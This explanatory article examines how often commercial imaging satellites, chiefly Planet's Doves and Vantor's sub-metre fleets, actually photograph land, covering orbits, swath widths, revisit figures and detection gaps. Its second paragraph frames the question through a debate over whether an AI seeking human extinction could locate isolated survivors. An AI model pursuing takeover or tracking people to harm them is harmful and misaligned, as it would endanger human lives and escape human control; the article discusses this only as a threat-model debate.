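# Commercial imaging satellites and near-continuous watch over human activity on Earth

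## How imaging satellites see the ground

Commercial imaging satellites carry cameras or radars, and their owners sell the pictures. Together, private companies photograph almost all of the Earth's land about once a day at about 3 metres per pixel, and they can photograph chosen places many times a day at 30 to 50 centimetres per pixel. Public agencies also fly imaging satellites, such as the European Union's Sentinel-2 satellites, which map the land every few days at 10 metres per pixel.

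How soon imaging satellites would detect new human activity anywhere on land matters for disaster relief, military warning and a dispute about whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, argued in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that an AI trying to cause human extinction would struggle to reach communities that had isolated themselves from a pandemic. AISafety.info's *Wouldn’t AI takeover leave survivors?*, however, argues that the AI's industry would eventually make the planet unlivable for anyone left. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* argues that an AI already in control would have no reason to hurry.

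### Low orbits and the mid-morning pass

Most imaging satellites fly in low Earth orbit, many of them about 500 kilometres up. At that height, a satellite circles the Earth in about 95 minutes, or about 15 times a day. Higher satellites move more slowly and take longer to complete an orbit. NASA's *Catalog of Earth Satellite Orbits* gives the examples of a research satellite at 705 kilometres, which takes about 99 minutes, and a weather satellite at about 36,000 kilometres, which takes almost exactly a day. If that higher orbit lies over the equator, the satellite keeps pace with the turning Earth and stays above one spot, with a constant view of the same face of the planet.

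A satellite in geostationary orbit, about 36,000 kilometres up, has a constant view of the same part of the Earth, but it is too far away to see fine detail. A camera that records 30-centimetre pixels from 500 kilometres would record pixels more than 20 metres wide from that height. A satellite in low orbit gets a sharper view, but only briefly, because the point directly beneath it moves over the ground at about 7 kilometres a second. The Earth also turns under the orbit, so each circuit crosses the equator about 2,600 kilometres west of the one before. This allows a satellite whose orbit passes near the poles to cover the whole planet over successive circuits.

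Most optical satellites use a sun-synchronous orbit, a near-polar orbit that crosses each latitude at about the same local solar time every day. The Earth bulges slightly at the equator, and the pull of the bulge slowly rotates the plane of the orbit. When the orbit is tilted about 98 degrees to the equator, the plane rotates about one degree a day, matching the Earth's movement around the Sun, so the orbit keeps nearly the same angle to the sunlight all year. NASA's Terra satellite, for example, crosses the equator over Brazil at about 10:30 in the morning local time. On its next orbit, 99 minutes later, it crosses the equator over Ecuador or Colombia, again at about 10:30 local time.

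Pictures of the same place are easier to compare when the lighting is similar. If one shows a valley at nine in the morning and the next shows it at three in the afternoon, the shadows will have moved, and a person or program searching for changes will find many differences that don't reflect changes on the ground. Even in a sun-synchronous orbit, the Sun's height varies with the seasons, so it is best to compare pictures taken in the same season of different years.

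Mid-morning is a compromise between light and cloud. Earlier in the day the Sun is low and the light weak, and later, in many regions, cloud builds up as the ground warms. According to eoPortal's *Copernicus Sentinel-2*, the mission's planners chose 10:30 as the best balance between little cloud and good sunlight, and the time is also close to that of the older Landsat satellites, so analysts can combine the two records. *Spacecraft and Missions* (Sanchez and Canton, 2018) gives 9:30 to 10:30 as the usual range for Earth observation. An optical satellite that always passes at 10:30 never photographs the ground in the afternoon, and it will miss a convoy that moves only at dusk even if it passes over every day.

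### Why a sharper camera covers a narrower strip

Companies usually describe a camera by its "resolution", meaning its ground sample distance (GSD), the width of ground that one pixel covers. Because pixels have two dimensions, reducing the GSD from 70 to 30 centimetres produces more than five times as much data for the same piece of ground, according to Maxar's *Satellite Imagery*, and reducing it from 3 metres to 30 centimetres produces a hundred times as much.

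A satellite's swath is the width of the strip it images in one pass. A camera has a limited number of pixels in a row across its line of flight, and the swath is roughly that number times the GSD. Sentinel-2 covers a strip 290 kilometres wide with 10-metre pixels, which works out at about 29,000 pixels across. The Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation* lists a 10-kilometre swath and 34-centimetre pixels for WorldView Legion, the newest satellites of the US company Vantor (called Maxar until 2025), which is also about 29,000 pixels across. Sentinel-2 covers a strip 29 times as wide with a similar number of pixels, so it records much less detail.

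Satellites with smaller pixels usually image a narrower strip of ground, but engineers can offset this by adding more pixels. IKONOS, launched in 1999, had 82-centimetre pixels and an 11-kilometre strip, while WorldView-3, launched fifteen years later, had 31-centimetre pixels and a 13-kilometre strip. However, a wider row of pixels needs a telescope that stays sharp across the whole row, and the satellite must store the extra data and radio it down. Sentinel-2 has to compress its data from 1.3 gigabits a second to 450 megabits a second.

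A narrow strip means a long wait. NASA's *Resolution* compares two of the agency's own instruments: MODIS, whose pixels are 250 metres to a kilometre wide, covers the Earth every one to two days, while the much sharper camera on Landsat 8 needs 16. Simple arithmetic gives the general case. The equator is about 40,000 kilometres long, and a satellite crosses it in daylight 14 or 15 times a day. With a 290-kilometre strip, one satellite covers about 4,100 kilometres of equator daily and needs ten days for all of it, and a pair needs five, which is the published figure for Sentinel-2. With a 25-kilometre strip, daily coverage takes more than a hundred satellites. With a 10-kilometre strip, a single satellite pointing straight down would need about nine months. (Away from the equator the strips crowd together and the wait is shorter.)

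### Chances to look and pictures taken

Satellites with the sharpest cameras tilt to aim at their targets rather than waiting to pass directly over them. The point directly below a satellite is its nadir, and aiming the camera to the side, ahead or behind is called off-nadir viewing. Maxar says WorldView-3 can swing its aim from San Francisco to Las Vegas in as little as 15 seconds. From its height of 617 kilometres, a tilt of 30 degrees reaches ground about 360 kilometres to the side. With tilts of up to 30 degrees to either side, the satellite's field of regard, or all the ground it could point its camera at, is more than 700 kilometres wide, although the strip it records is still only about 13 kilometres wide.

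Tilting makes images somewhat less sharp, because the ground is farther away and the camera views it at a slant. At 30 degrees, a pixel that would cover 31 centimetres of ground on each side covers roughly 36 by 43 centimetres. Tall buildings and steep hills also hide whatever lies behind them. The larger drawback is that while the camera points at one town, it records nothing of the rest of the 700 kilometres it can reach by tilting.

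Figures for "revisit" mislead people who mistake opportunities for images. A revisit opportunity is a pass on which a satellite could image a given place, whether or not it does. The achieved revisit interval is the time between images that an operator took and published. Maxar advertised up to 15 revisits a day with WorldView Legion, a figure best read as a count of opportunities at favourable places. Even without any tilting, the two measures can differ widely. Sentinel-2 passes over a place on the equator every five days, but the mission's stated aim over Europe and Africa is a cloud-free product every 15 to 30 days.

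Burke, Driscoll and colleagues (2020), in *Using satellite imagery to understand and promote sustainable development*, measured how often satellites actually produced usable images. They drew 100 places at random in Africa and 100 in the United States and the European Union, counted the optical images from 2010 and 2019 with less than 30 per cent cloud, and divided the count by the number of places and days. For pixels of 1 to 5 metres, usable images went from several a year to several a week, in Africa as much as in the richer regions. For pixels under a metre, the rate in Africa had barely improved over the decade and still lagged behind. Places with more people were more likely to be sampled, so remote areas, where new activity would be hardest to notice, may well have had fewer usable images than these figures suggest. The figures also predate the newest sub-metre fleets.

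Coverage is the area imaged in a given time. Before the WorldView Legion satellites, Maxar added about 3.8 million square kilometres of imagery to its archive each day, and it expected the new satellites to double that. The Earth has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so 3.8 million is at most about 2.5 per cent of it, and less if some images showed the same ground. An operator can have many chances a day to photograph any one port and still leave nearly all land unphotographed.

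### Monitoring and tasking

Operators run imaging satellites in two ways. In broad-area monitoring, the operator routinely images everything below, without a customer's request. The Sentinel-2 satellites do this for all land from 56 degrees south to about 84 degrees north, which eoPortal describes as carpet mapping. The US company Planet does it with small satellites that cover the land nearly every day. In tasking, someone orders a satellite to image a chosen place. The sharpest commercial cameras are used mostly for tasking because they image strips so narrow that broad-area monitoring is largely impractical.

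Tasking is poorly suited to discovering something new because customers order images of places they already care about, such as a naval base or a flooded town. Few people would pay for a picture of an empty valley where they have no reason to expect anything. The first sign of activity there has to come from broad-area monitoring, which has coarser pixels, or from a source other than satellites. It makes sense to task a high-resolution satellite only after that sign appears. Analysts call this sequence tip and cue.

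Optical imaging records reflected sunlight, so it needs daylight and a clear sky. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) works at night and through cloud because the satellite sends out its own pulses of microwaves and records the echoes, and these waves, which are centimetres long or longer, pass through cloud. Such long waves would normally produce a blurred picture. According to NASA's *What is Synthetic Aperture Radar?*, a satellite would need an antenna about 4,250 metres long to capture 10-metre detail at a wavelength of about 5 centimetres. SAR instead combines the echoes that a short antenna gathers at many points along its path to simulate a much longer antenna, the "synthetic aperture". Brightness in a radar image depends on shape, roughness and moisture instead of colour. Walls and other upright structures stand out because the pulse bounces off the ground and then off the wall, straight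 back to the satellite.

### From IKONOS to fleets

The United States launched Landsat 1, the first civilian Earth observation satellite, in 1972, but private firms played little part for the next two decades. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act, a US law of 1992, allowed companies to operate imaging satellites and sell the pictures, according to Trajectory Magazine's *Celebrating IKONOS* (2019). Three early commercial satellites failed during or soon after launch, according to Maxar's *The Satellite That Started a Revolution*. The company Space Imaging lost its first IKONOS in April 1999, launched an identical satellite that September, and began selling images on 1 January 2000, according to ESA's *IKONOS-2*. A competitor's QuickBird followed in 2001 with pixels of about 60 centimetres. The firms later merged into what is now Vantor, and by 2014 their satellites had reached a pixel size of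 31 centimetres. That has changed little since, and the six WorldView Legion satellites of 2024 and 2025 are very slightly coarser. The industry has since grown mainly by launching more satellites. In 2017 Planet launched 88 satellites in February and 48 in July, each built to a standard design of 10 by 10 by 30 centimetres, and used them to reach near-daily coverage of all land. Burke and colleagues report that about 713 non-military Earth observation satellites were operating by early 2020, three quarters of them launched in the previous five years.

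### The claim in five conditions

With fleets of this size, it is tempting to say that nothing new can happen on land without a satellite operator knowing of it within days. For that to be true of any particular camp, road or clearing, five things have to hold:

1. A satellite images the place within days of the activity's start.
2. The sign of activity is large enough to show at the GSD of that image.
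3. The view is clear, meaning that the place is lit and free of cloud, haze and shadow, or else a radar image serves instead.
4. A person or a program notices the change, and does so among all the false alarms that harmless changes set off.
5. A closer look, usually with a sharper camera, confirms what the change is.

If each of the five conditions held 90% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together only about 59% of the time. Repeated passes help more in some cases than in others. In a desert, an image taken a day later is a nearly independent chance to meet the conditions, so a week of images can make up for several failures. Under a rainforest's wet-season cloud, the third condition can fail on every optical pass for weeks. An activity too small for the pixels will fail the second condition on every pass for as long as it stays small.

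## Daily imaging of all land

The first condition, that a satellite images the place at all, depends mostly on Planet, a company founded in San Francisco in 2010. Planet runs a fleet of small satellites called Doves, each weighing less than 6 kilograms, and sells their pictures under the name PlanetScope. One Dove would need almost three months to photograph the whole equator, but the fleet does it in about a day because about a hundred Doves follow one another over the ground every morning.

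### How the Doves scan the land

In 2014, Planet began launching Doves in large batches it calls flocks. It released many of the early ones from the International Space Station, whose orbit is tilted 51.6 degrees to the equator. Those satellites never passed beyond about 52 degrees north or south, and they crossed the equator at varying times of day. The archive from those years has gaps (Frazier and Hemingway, 2021, *A Technical Review of Planet Smallsat Data*). Two large launches in 2017 put 136 Doves into sun-synchronous orbits and brought near-daily coverage. All 136 have since fallen out of orbit, according to astronomer Jonathan McDowell's running count, *Planet Launch Statistics* (Jonathan's Space Pages).

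The Doves now fly about 475 to 525 kilometres up and cross the equator between 9:30 and 11:30 in the morning. Many follow one another in the same orbit, and the Earth's rotation spreads their image strips across the land. At the equator the ground moves east by about 28 kilometres a minute. If one Dove images a strip 32.5 kilometres wide and the next arrives 70 seconds later, the ground has moved by the width of one strip, so the second Dove images the neighbouring strip to the west. When the first Dove comes round again after about 95 minutes, the ground has moved about 2,640 kilometres, and the satellites behind the first have imaged that distance strip by strip.

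The current model is the SuperDove. According to Planet, its 47-megapixel sensor captures a frame of 32.5 by 19.6 kilometres. The frame is about 8,800 pixels across, less than a third of Sentinel-2's 29,000. Eight colour filters lie in stripes across the sensor. As the satellite moves forward, each piece of ground passes under every stripe, and Planet's software stacks the successive frames into one picture with eight colour bands. The Doves' cameras have a GSD of 3.7 to 4.2 metres, depending on their height, and Planet resamples the pictures to the 3-metre pixel size given in descriptions of PlanetScope.

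Because Planet uses many small cameras, neighbouring pictures often come from different satellites at slightly different times, and the same field can look brighter in one than in the other. Frazier and Hemingway also collected independent checks of how accurately Planet places its pictures on the map, with errors of between 4.8 and 19 metres, while Planet's official figure is under 10 metres. An error of 10 metres shifts a picture by about three pixels, which is enough for a program comparing two days to mistake the edge of an existing roof for a change. The first two generations of Dove cameras also recorded the same colours differently, by as much as 20 per cent, but this matters less for new pictures because all the Doves now working are SuperDoves.

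### The smallest fleet that could do it

The equator is the hardest part of the Earth to cover. It is 40,075 kilometres long, or about 1,233 SuperDove strips, each 32.5 kilometres wide. A satellite that circles the Earth every 95 minutes crosses the equator in daylight about 15.2 times a day. About 81 SuperDoves (1,233 ÷ 15.2) could therefore image every point on the equator once a day, provided that none failed or drifted out of place and no strips overlapped. The same calculation gives 110 for the earlier Doves, whose strips were about 24 kilometres wide.

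A real fleet needs a margin above that, because satellites fail and drift, and their strips have to overlap slightly to avoid gaps. Away from the equator, the same fleet already has this margin. The circle of latitude at 60 degrees north is half as long as the equator, so a fleet that passes over each point on the equator once a day passes over each point at that latitude about twice. Both passes fall in the same morning, however, so the second adds less than a late-afternoon pass would.

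### How many Doves are working

Published figures for the size of the fleet differ by a factor of two or more. Planet's 2026 product page claims "hundreds" of PlanetScope satellites. Its technical documentation gives more than 180, and *From Forest to Future Capital* (2026), a study of the construction of Indonesia's new capital, repeats that figure. It seems to be a few years out of date, because Frazier and Hemingway reported more than 180 in orbit in 2021, when three generations of camera were flying together.

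Lists of individual satellites are better evidence. On 1 December 2026, Jonathan's Space Pages listed 128 of the 362 SuperDoves launched as working. Data consultant Mark Litwintschik found fewer in early September, when he downloaded the file in which Planet publishes its satellites' orbits (Litwintschik, 2026, *Planet Labs' Open Satellite Feed*). The file listed 97 satellites of all types. At least 11 were Planet's SkySats and Pelicans, which take sharper images of chosen places, so at most 86 were Doves.

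Timing explains part of the difference. McDowell's table includes 19 satellites, most of them SuperDoves, from a rocket that flew on 1 October (NASA, *Transporter-18 SmallSats Encapsulation*, 2026). The rest is probably due to what each list counts. Outside observers can more easily tell whether a satellite is in its working orbit than whether its camera still works, so 128 may be somewhat high. Planet's file may leave out satellites that still take pictures. A range of roughly 100 to 130 seems fair for December 2026, comfortably above the minimum of 81 but far below "hundreds".

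The number also depends on constant replacement. Planet designs each Dove to last two or three years, and at this height the thin upper air gradually drags them down. All 36 SuperDoves launched in January 2023 are gone. Of the 37 Planet satellites launched that November, 10 still work. Planet added 36 SuperDoves in late 2025, as Ex Terra JSC's *High-Resolution Pelican-5, Pelican-6 Satellites Now in Orbit* reported, before the smaller batch of October 2026. If it stopped launching, the fleet would probably drop below 81 within about two years. (Planet also wants to speed up a new broad-area fleet called Owl, according to Aviation Week's *Planet Eyes Faster Owl Constellation Fielding* (2026).)

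### What the fleet delivered in 2020

In *A global analysis of the temporal availability of PlanetScope*, Roy, Huang and colleagues (2021) measured how often the fleet actually imaged the world's land, which the number of satellites alone doesn't show. They used all 175.8 million publicly available PlanetScope images from 1 December 2019 to 30 November 2020, taken by a fleet of between 100 and 133 satellites in any one month. They laid a grid of 4.7 million points, 5.6 kilometres apart, over the world's land and calculated the average time between images for each point.

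The median of these averages was 30.3 hours between images, or about 290 images a year. Nine per cent of the points had no images. Those points represent some 13 million square kilometres, mostly in the interiors of Greenland and Antarctica, where there is very little human activity.

This is the revisit interval achieved, and it is longer than the number of passes overhead would suggest. A fleet of about 117 satellites, each imaging a strip 24 kilometres wide, should pass over each point on the equator about every 23 hours, and over most other places more often. At least a quarter of the chances to image a typical place seem to result in no catalogued image. Roy and colleagues give several reasons for the uneven results, including the satellites' different orbits, winter darkness at high latitudes, changes in the fleet during the year, and images that Planet withheld because it could not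 locate them on the map.

An average can also hide long gaps. If a satellite images a place every day for 20 days and then not at all for 10, the average interval is a day and a half, but a camp that appears on day 21 goes unphotographed for ten days. Burke and colleagues similarly warn that an average below one day in their own revisit figures does not mean a cloudless picture every day. Coverage of individual places can be much worse than the median. Researchers studying flattened crops in north-east China for *A Simple and Robust Spectral Index for Identifying Lodged Maize* gathered Planet images from three days in September 2020. The usable images covered 83 per cent of one study area and only 20 per cent of the other.

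Nearly all the images are taken during the same part of the day. Roy and colleagues found that the most common overpass times for the three generations of camera flying in 2020 were 10:03, 10:16 and 10:29 a.m. For each generation, 90% of images were taken within a window of 1.5 to 2.25 hours. Even a place imaged every day therefore goes unwatched from about noon until the next morning.

The main change to the fleet since 2020 is that its cameras now cover wider strips. If the achieved interval shrinks in proportion as the total width swept by the fleet grows, 100 to 130 SuperDoves should bring the median down to between 20 and 26 hours. This extrapolation assumes that the satellites are as well spaced as they were in 2020 and that Planet loses the same share of pictures. If the fleet has only 86 Doves, the most that Litwintschik's list allows, it would sweep the same total width as in 2020,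 and the median would still be about 30 hours.

### Why capacity figures do not settle the matter

The figures Planet and its partners publish for how much ground the fleet can photograph in a day also vary. ESA gives 200 million square kilometres. Planet's current product page gives up to 300 million, while a brochure from Planet (2021) and NASA's *CSDA Vendor* page both give about 350 million. The lowest figure matches an old Planet presentation from when the fleet had about 150 Doves with narrower cameras. On a newer version of its page, NASA gives only "hundreds of millions".

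Even the lowest of these figures exceeds the 149 million square kilometres of land on Earth, yet a typical place waited more than a day for its next image in 2020, partly because much of the surplus capacity goes to photographing the same ground again. A SuperDove passes over roughly 10 million square kilometres of sunlit surface a day, of which a little under 3 million is land. A fleet of 128 could therefore photograph about 370 million square kilometres of land daily, which is close to the higher published figures. But the passes are unevenly spread, and such a fleet would cover a point at 60 degrees north about three times in a morning and a point on the equator about one and a half times. Cloudy images also use up capacity.

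NASA's pages also list a maximum of 20,000 square kilometres of imagery per orbit. Taken literally, that would limit 128 satellites to about 39 million square kilometres a day, a quarter of the land and too little for near-daily coverage. The figure presumably dates from an older camera or describes a single unbroken strip. Roy and colleagues' count of images is stronger evidence than specification sheets.

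### What "daily" leaves out

In Planet's help article *Does Planet publish daily imagery?*, Machado (2026) writes that the company "aspires" to daily coverage of land. It does not image the oceans, its orbits do not reach the poles, and it misses some land because of the atmosphere and occasional problems with scheduling or orbits. Planet's brochure includes coral atolls and waters close to shore in the daily scan, which would therefore cover a new jetty but not a ship in mid-ocean.

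The Doves image land up to 81.5 degrees north and south, and only where the Sun is more than 10 degrees above the horizon. The sunlight limit affects far more people than the latitude limit. Around the December solstice, the mid-morning Sun stays below 10 degrees everywhere north of about 56 degrees north. At 60 degrees north, roughly the latitude of Oslo, Helsinki and Saint Petersburg, the gap in imaging lasts about two months. Northern Canada and most of Siberia, which are among the largest sparsely populated areas on Earth, go without daily images for at least that long each winter.

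Planet does not publish every image the Doves take. Its software places each image on the map by matching features in it to reference images of the same ground. When the software finds too few matches, the location is only approximate. According to Planet, cloud causes about 95 per cent of these failures, and the rest come from extreme latitudes, difficult terrain and open water. Roy and colleagues also list featureless ground as a cause. This is a problem for anyone looking for new activity in empty places, because the software finds few features to match on a plain of sand or snow.

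Until July 2023 Planet withheld most pictures it could not place on the map. Since 19 July of that year it has published all such SuperDove pictures, marked as previews. A day missing from the catalogue before that date most likely means cloud, while a later gap more likely means a fault in the image or that no Dove photographed the place. The 30.3-hour figure from 2020 therefore reflects both how often the Doves took a picture and how often the ground was clear enough for Planet to place it. The same count made today would give a shorter interval even if the fleet had not improved, because it would include many pictures of solid cloud.

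Planet still does not publish pictures that it cannot process into a finished composite, which it says are a small percentage of the total. It labels the rest "standard" or "test" quality. The requirements for a standard picture include at least 200 matched points on the ground and colour bands that line up to within 0.3 of a pixel. Most test pictures are usable, but a program that compares only standard pictures will have pictures from fewer days.

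None of these rules guarantees a clear view, and a published image can be mostly cloud. *Upscaling methane fluxes from peatlands across a drainage gradient in Ireland* reports obtaining between 19 and 35 images with less than 10 per cent cloud for each of three Irish bogs over the whole of 2020 and 2021.

### From the camera to the customer

Planet publishes its images in stages, so how soon a customer can get one depends on how much processing they want. Pictures that the software cannot yet place on the map, less than 20 per cent of the total, first appear as previews. If the software later places them, they usually move to the standard stage 4 to 6 hours afterwards. A picture that is still a preview 48 hours after the satellite took it stays one. A standard picture becomes final after another 12 to 24 hours, with no more planned changes to its description.

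Programs that search for change often need pictures corrected for haze and lighting, because haze can otherwise look like a change on the ground. Planet's corrected version usually takes 8 to 12 hours longer than the basic picture. Planet gives a latency of 48 hours for a further product, which also masks out cloud and aligns the pictures to within a pixel.

Under a clear sky at a typical place, a Dove would probably photograph new activity within about a day after it begins. The most carefully prepared version of the picture would follow two days later, but a basic version would be available much sooner. Pictures from a newly launched Dove take longer because Planet holds them back while it tests the satellite, then publishes them all at once.

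Contracts and company decisions can add far more delay than processing does. Researchers who get PlanetScope data through NASA normally receive it 30 days after the satellite took it. In April 2026 Planet announced an indefinite hold on all its imagery of the Middle East since 9 March because of the conflict in Iran and Lebanon, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). Satellites can keep taking pictures during such a hold, so the company can still have a daily record of a region that its customers cannot see.

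## Sub-metre satellites and what their revisit rates mean

The Doves photograph nearly all land about once a day, but their pixels are too coarse to show much detail. Satellites with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres show far more. Vantor's fleet would need weeks to photograph all land once, even though the company advertises 15 revisits a day.

### The fleets in late 2026

Vantor claims the largest daily capacity of any commercial provider. Six of its ten satellites are WorldView Legions, and the other four date from 2007 to 2014. Besides its Doves, Planet runs the SkySats and their successors, the Pelicans, for tasking. The other main operators are BlackSky in the US, Airbus in Europe, Satellogic (founded in Argentina) and several Chinese companies.

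In the table below, the Vantor figures come from the company and the Polar Geospatial Center. The SkySat and Pelican figures come mostly from *Planet*, a product page by the reseller UP42. Most launch counts come from newspace.im's *Optical Earth Observation Constellations*, which runs to the end of July 2026. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

| Fleet | Satellites | GSD | Swath | Claimed revisits | Daily capacity |
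|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorldView Legion (Vantor) | 6 | 34 cm | 10 km | 15 a day, with the older four | 7.7 million km², with the older four |
| WorldView-1, -2, -3 and GeoEye-1 (Vantor) | 4 | 31–50 cm | 13–18 km | see above | 3.3 million km² of the above |
| SkySat (Planet) | 15 | 50 cm | 5.9 km | 9 a day, with Pelican | – |
| Pelican (Planet) | 10, of which 7 on offer | 50 cm | 8 km | see above | – |
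| BlackSky | 24 launched, all generations | 35 cm (Gen-3) | – | – | – |
| Pléiades Neo (Airbus) | 2 | 30 cm | 14 km | – | – |
| Satellogic | 53 launched | about 70 cm to 1 m | – | – | – |
| Jilin-1 (China) | 190 launched | mostly 50 cm to 1 m | varies widely | – | – |
| SuperView-1 and SuperView Neo (China) | 8 launched | 30–50 cm | – | – | – |
| Beijing-3B (China) | 1 | 30 cm | – | – | – |

Launch counts overstate the number of working satellites. Airbus launched four Pléiades Neo satellites, according to newspace.im's list, but a rocket failure in December 2022 destroyed two of them. China launched the first Jilin-1 satellites in 2015, and some of the 190 have presumably stopped working since.

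Planet had ten Pelicans in orbit in early September, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Reports Financial Results for Second Quarter of Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), while UP42 offers pictures from seven. The other three are probably two technology demonstrators and a satellite that belongs to someone else. *Satellite*, an entry in a World Meteorological Organization database, describes the first Pelican as a demonstrator, and Planet describes Pelican-11, launched in July, the same way. One of the three Pelicans launched in May serves the Swedish Armed Forces, according to Planet Labs' *Planet Launches Three Additional High-Resolution Pelican Satellites* (2026).

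BlackSky's count of 24 includes both older satellites and its sharper third generation, Gen-3. SatNews reported in May 2026 that the company planned at least four more Gen-3 launches by the end of the year. The newest Gen-3 satellite at the time had delivered pictures within 12 hours of its launch in March.

Vantor still depends heavily on its older satellites. According to the Polar Geospatial Center's figures, WorldView-1, WorldView-2, WorldView-3 and GeoEye-1 can together image about 3.3 million square kilometres a day, more than 40 per cent of the capacity Vantor claims for all ten of its satellites. WorldView-1 has been in orbit for 19 years and GeoEye-1 for 18.

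### What "15 times a day" counts

WorldView Legion satellites fly at about 518 kilometres and can tilt up to 30 degrees to image ground about 300 kilometres to either side. This gives each satellite a field of regard about 600 kilometres wide, 60 times the width of the strip its camera records. A Legion in a near-polar orbit crosses the equator in daylight about 15 times a day. Those crossings bring about 9,000 of the equator's 40,000 kilometres within reach a day, so any point on the equator comes within reach about once every four days.

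The same calculation for all ten Vantor satellites, some of which fly higher and can image places farther to the side, gives about 2.5 imaging opportunities a day at the equator. Tilting the satellites up to 45 degrees would raise that to about 4.5, but the pictures would be coarser and more slanted. Getting 15 a day requires a location at a more favourable latitude.

As with the Doves, places at high latitudes get more passes. Musienko, Jacquet and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage Biases in High-Resolution Satellite Imagery*, simulated a single SkySat's passes over 30 days and counted about 80 near the equator and about 1,000 near the poles. The count stayed fairly constant between 50 degrees south and 50 degrees north, where most people live.

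Operators can add passes over populated latitudes by using a different orbit. A satellite whose orbit is tilted 45 degrees to the equator never goes beyond 45 degrees north or south, and it spends much of each circuit near those limits. Vantor put some of its Legion satellites into such orbits. They pass over a city at about 40 degrees north much more often than over one on the equator, so "up to 15" probably describes places near 40 degrees.

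Revisit rates for Planet's full Pelican fleet would also depend on latitude. According to The Next Web (2026), the 32 satellites could revisit any point on Earth up to ten times a day, and points at favourable latitudes up to 30 times.

UP42 lists nine revisits a day for SkySat and Pelican together, but each image covers little ground. Under the terms of sale, a customer who orders a new image names a single point and receives a scene of 5 by 5 kilometres, which may be up to 15 per cent cloud. Covering the Earth's land once would take about 6 million such scenes.

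The extra passes do help in one respect, because some come when the Doves are elsewhere. XOL Africa's *US satellite company Planet Labs captures Angola’s capital* (2026) includes one of the first pictures from Planet's latest high-resolution satellite, which shows Luanda's airport on 30 October. The file name gives the time as 14:40. If that is Universal Time, as is usual for satellite images, the local solar time was about half past three in the afternoon.

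### From one chosen place to all land

Vantor says it can photograph an area the size of Australia, about 7.7 million square kilometres, every day, including at least 3.5 million at 30-centimetre resolution. At 3.5 million a day, photographing all 149 million square kilometres of the Earth's land once would take about 43 days. At 7.7 million a day, with some of the pictures coarser, it would take about 19. Both figures assume no overlap between pictures and clear skies everywhere. If cloud spoiled half the pictures, half the land would still lack a clear image afterwards.

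An operator can use the same capacity to photograph a few places often or many places once. Suppose the Earth's land were divided into about 1.5 million squares, each 10 kilometres on a side. At 3.5 million square kilometres a day, Vantor could photograph 35,000 squares once, or 2.3 per cent of the total. If it photographed each chosen square 15 times, it could cover only about 2,300 squares, or 0.16 per cent. The fleet would then photograph a port in one of those squares more than once an hour in daylight, but record nothing of the remaining 99.8 per cent of the land. In practice it would cover fewer squares, because a satellite loses time turning from one target to the next.

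Photographing everything daily at this sharpness would take a much larger fleet. By the same count used for the Doves, about 4,000 strips as wide as the Legions' 10-kilometre swath fit around the equator, and one satellite images about 15 of them a day. A daily sweep would need about 265 such satellites, and Vantor has six. All 265 would have to point straight down and image without pause over sunlit land, leaving none free for customers' orders. Pelican's 8-kilometre swath would require about 325 satellites, or ten times Planet's planned fleet, and SkySat's 5.9-kilometre swath about 450.

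Capacity figures give a similar answer. The Polar Geospatial Center lists no daily capacity for the Legions, but it can be estimated in two ways from Vantor's totals. Subtracting the capacity of the four older satellites from the total of 7.7 million square kilometres a day, and dividing the rest among the Legions, leaves about 730,000 each. Doing the same with the 3.5 million collected at 30 centimetres, where only WorldView-3 has to be subtracted, leaves about 470,000. At those rates, photographing all land in a day would take about 200 to 320 Legions.

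Much wider cameras would reduce the number of satellites needed. Chang Guang, which operates Jilin-1, says its newer wide-field satellites image strips about 150 kilometres wide with half-metre pixels. At that width, 18 satellites imaging without pause could cover the whole equator in a day, but the amount of data would be a serious obstacle. One black-and-white image of all the Earth's land with half-metre pixels contains about 600 trillion pixels. At 11 bits per pixel, the depth that most of Vantor's cameras record, the image would take up about 800 terabytes before compression. Sending it uncompressed to the ground within a day would require an average of about 76 gigabits a second, about 170 times the compressed data rate of one Sentinel-2 satellite.

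### How many opportunities become pictures

Musienko and colleagues compared satellites' opportunities to take pictures with the pictures that companies offer for sale. To count the opportunities, they simulated each satellite's path minute by minute from published orbital data. They divided the Earth into a grid of squares about 500 kilometres on a side and counted an opportunity each time a satellite's path came within 250 kilometres of a square's centre. For the pictures, they collected catalogue records for 2017 to 2023 from Maxar, Planet and UP42, which also resells images from Airbus and from Chinese and Israeli operators.

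For satellites with pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres, the number of archived images was between 11 and 20 per cent of the number of simulated opportunities:

| Region | Opportunities a day | Archived images a day | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 422 | 64 | 14% |
| Americas, including Greenland | 954 | 116 | 12% |
| Asia and the Pacific | 643 | 135 | 20% |
| Europe, including all of Russia | 665 | 70 | 11% |

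The method understates how often operators use their chances to take images. About half of all passes happen at night, when an optical camera has nothing to record, and Musienko and colleagues describe no step that removes them. The simulation also seems to count some passes more than once. A SkySat comes close to each pole about 450 times in 30 days, once per orbit, but the simulation gives about 1,000 passes there. Finally, the study includes WorldView-4, which Maxar retired in 2019, and its low ratios of 7 to 12 per cent seem to pull the average down. WorldView-2, which worked throughout the period and has pixels of just under half a metre, had ratios of 22 to 29 per cent.

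The chance that a given pass photographed one particular valley is much smaller than even the low ratios of 11 to 20 per cent, unless a customer had ordered the picture. An image counts towards these ratios if its centre lies anywhere in a square of 250,000 square kilometres. A WorldView-3 strip 13 kilometres wide and 100 kilometres long covers about half of one per cent of that area.

The study's figures for the Doves are best set aside. Its allowance of 250 kilometres is reasonable for a satellite that tilts, and even a little narrow for WorldView-3, which can reach about 360 kilometres to the side. But the Doves point straight down and record a strip only 24 to 32 kilometres wide, so the simulation overstates their opportunities by a factor of roughly ten or more. Their ratio is only about 1 per cent. The image count also looks wrong. Musienko and colleagues give about 4,000 Dove images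 a day worldwide, whereas Roy and colleagues found 175.8 million in the catalogue for a single year, or about 480,000 a day.

Comparisons between sub-metre satellites are more reliable, because the same errors affect them all. Ratios for the Chinese satellite Beijing-3B ranged from 2 per cent in the Americas to 11 per cent in Asia and the Pacific, while those for Pléiades Neo ranged from 9 per cent in Europe to 25 per cent in Asia and the Pacific. Satellites in similar orbits have similar opportunities to photograph each region, so these differences reflect where operators chose to point their cameras and which of their pictures they put on sale.

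### Who gets photographed

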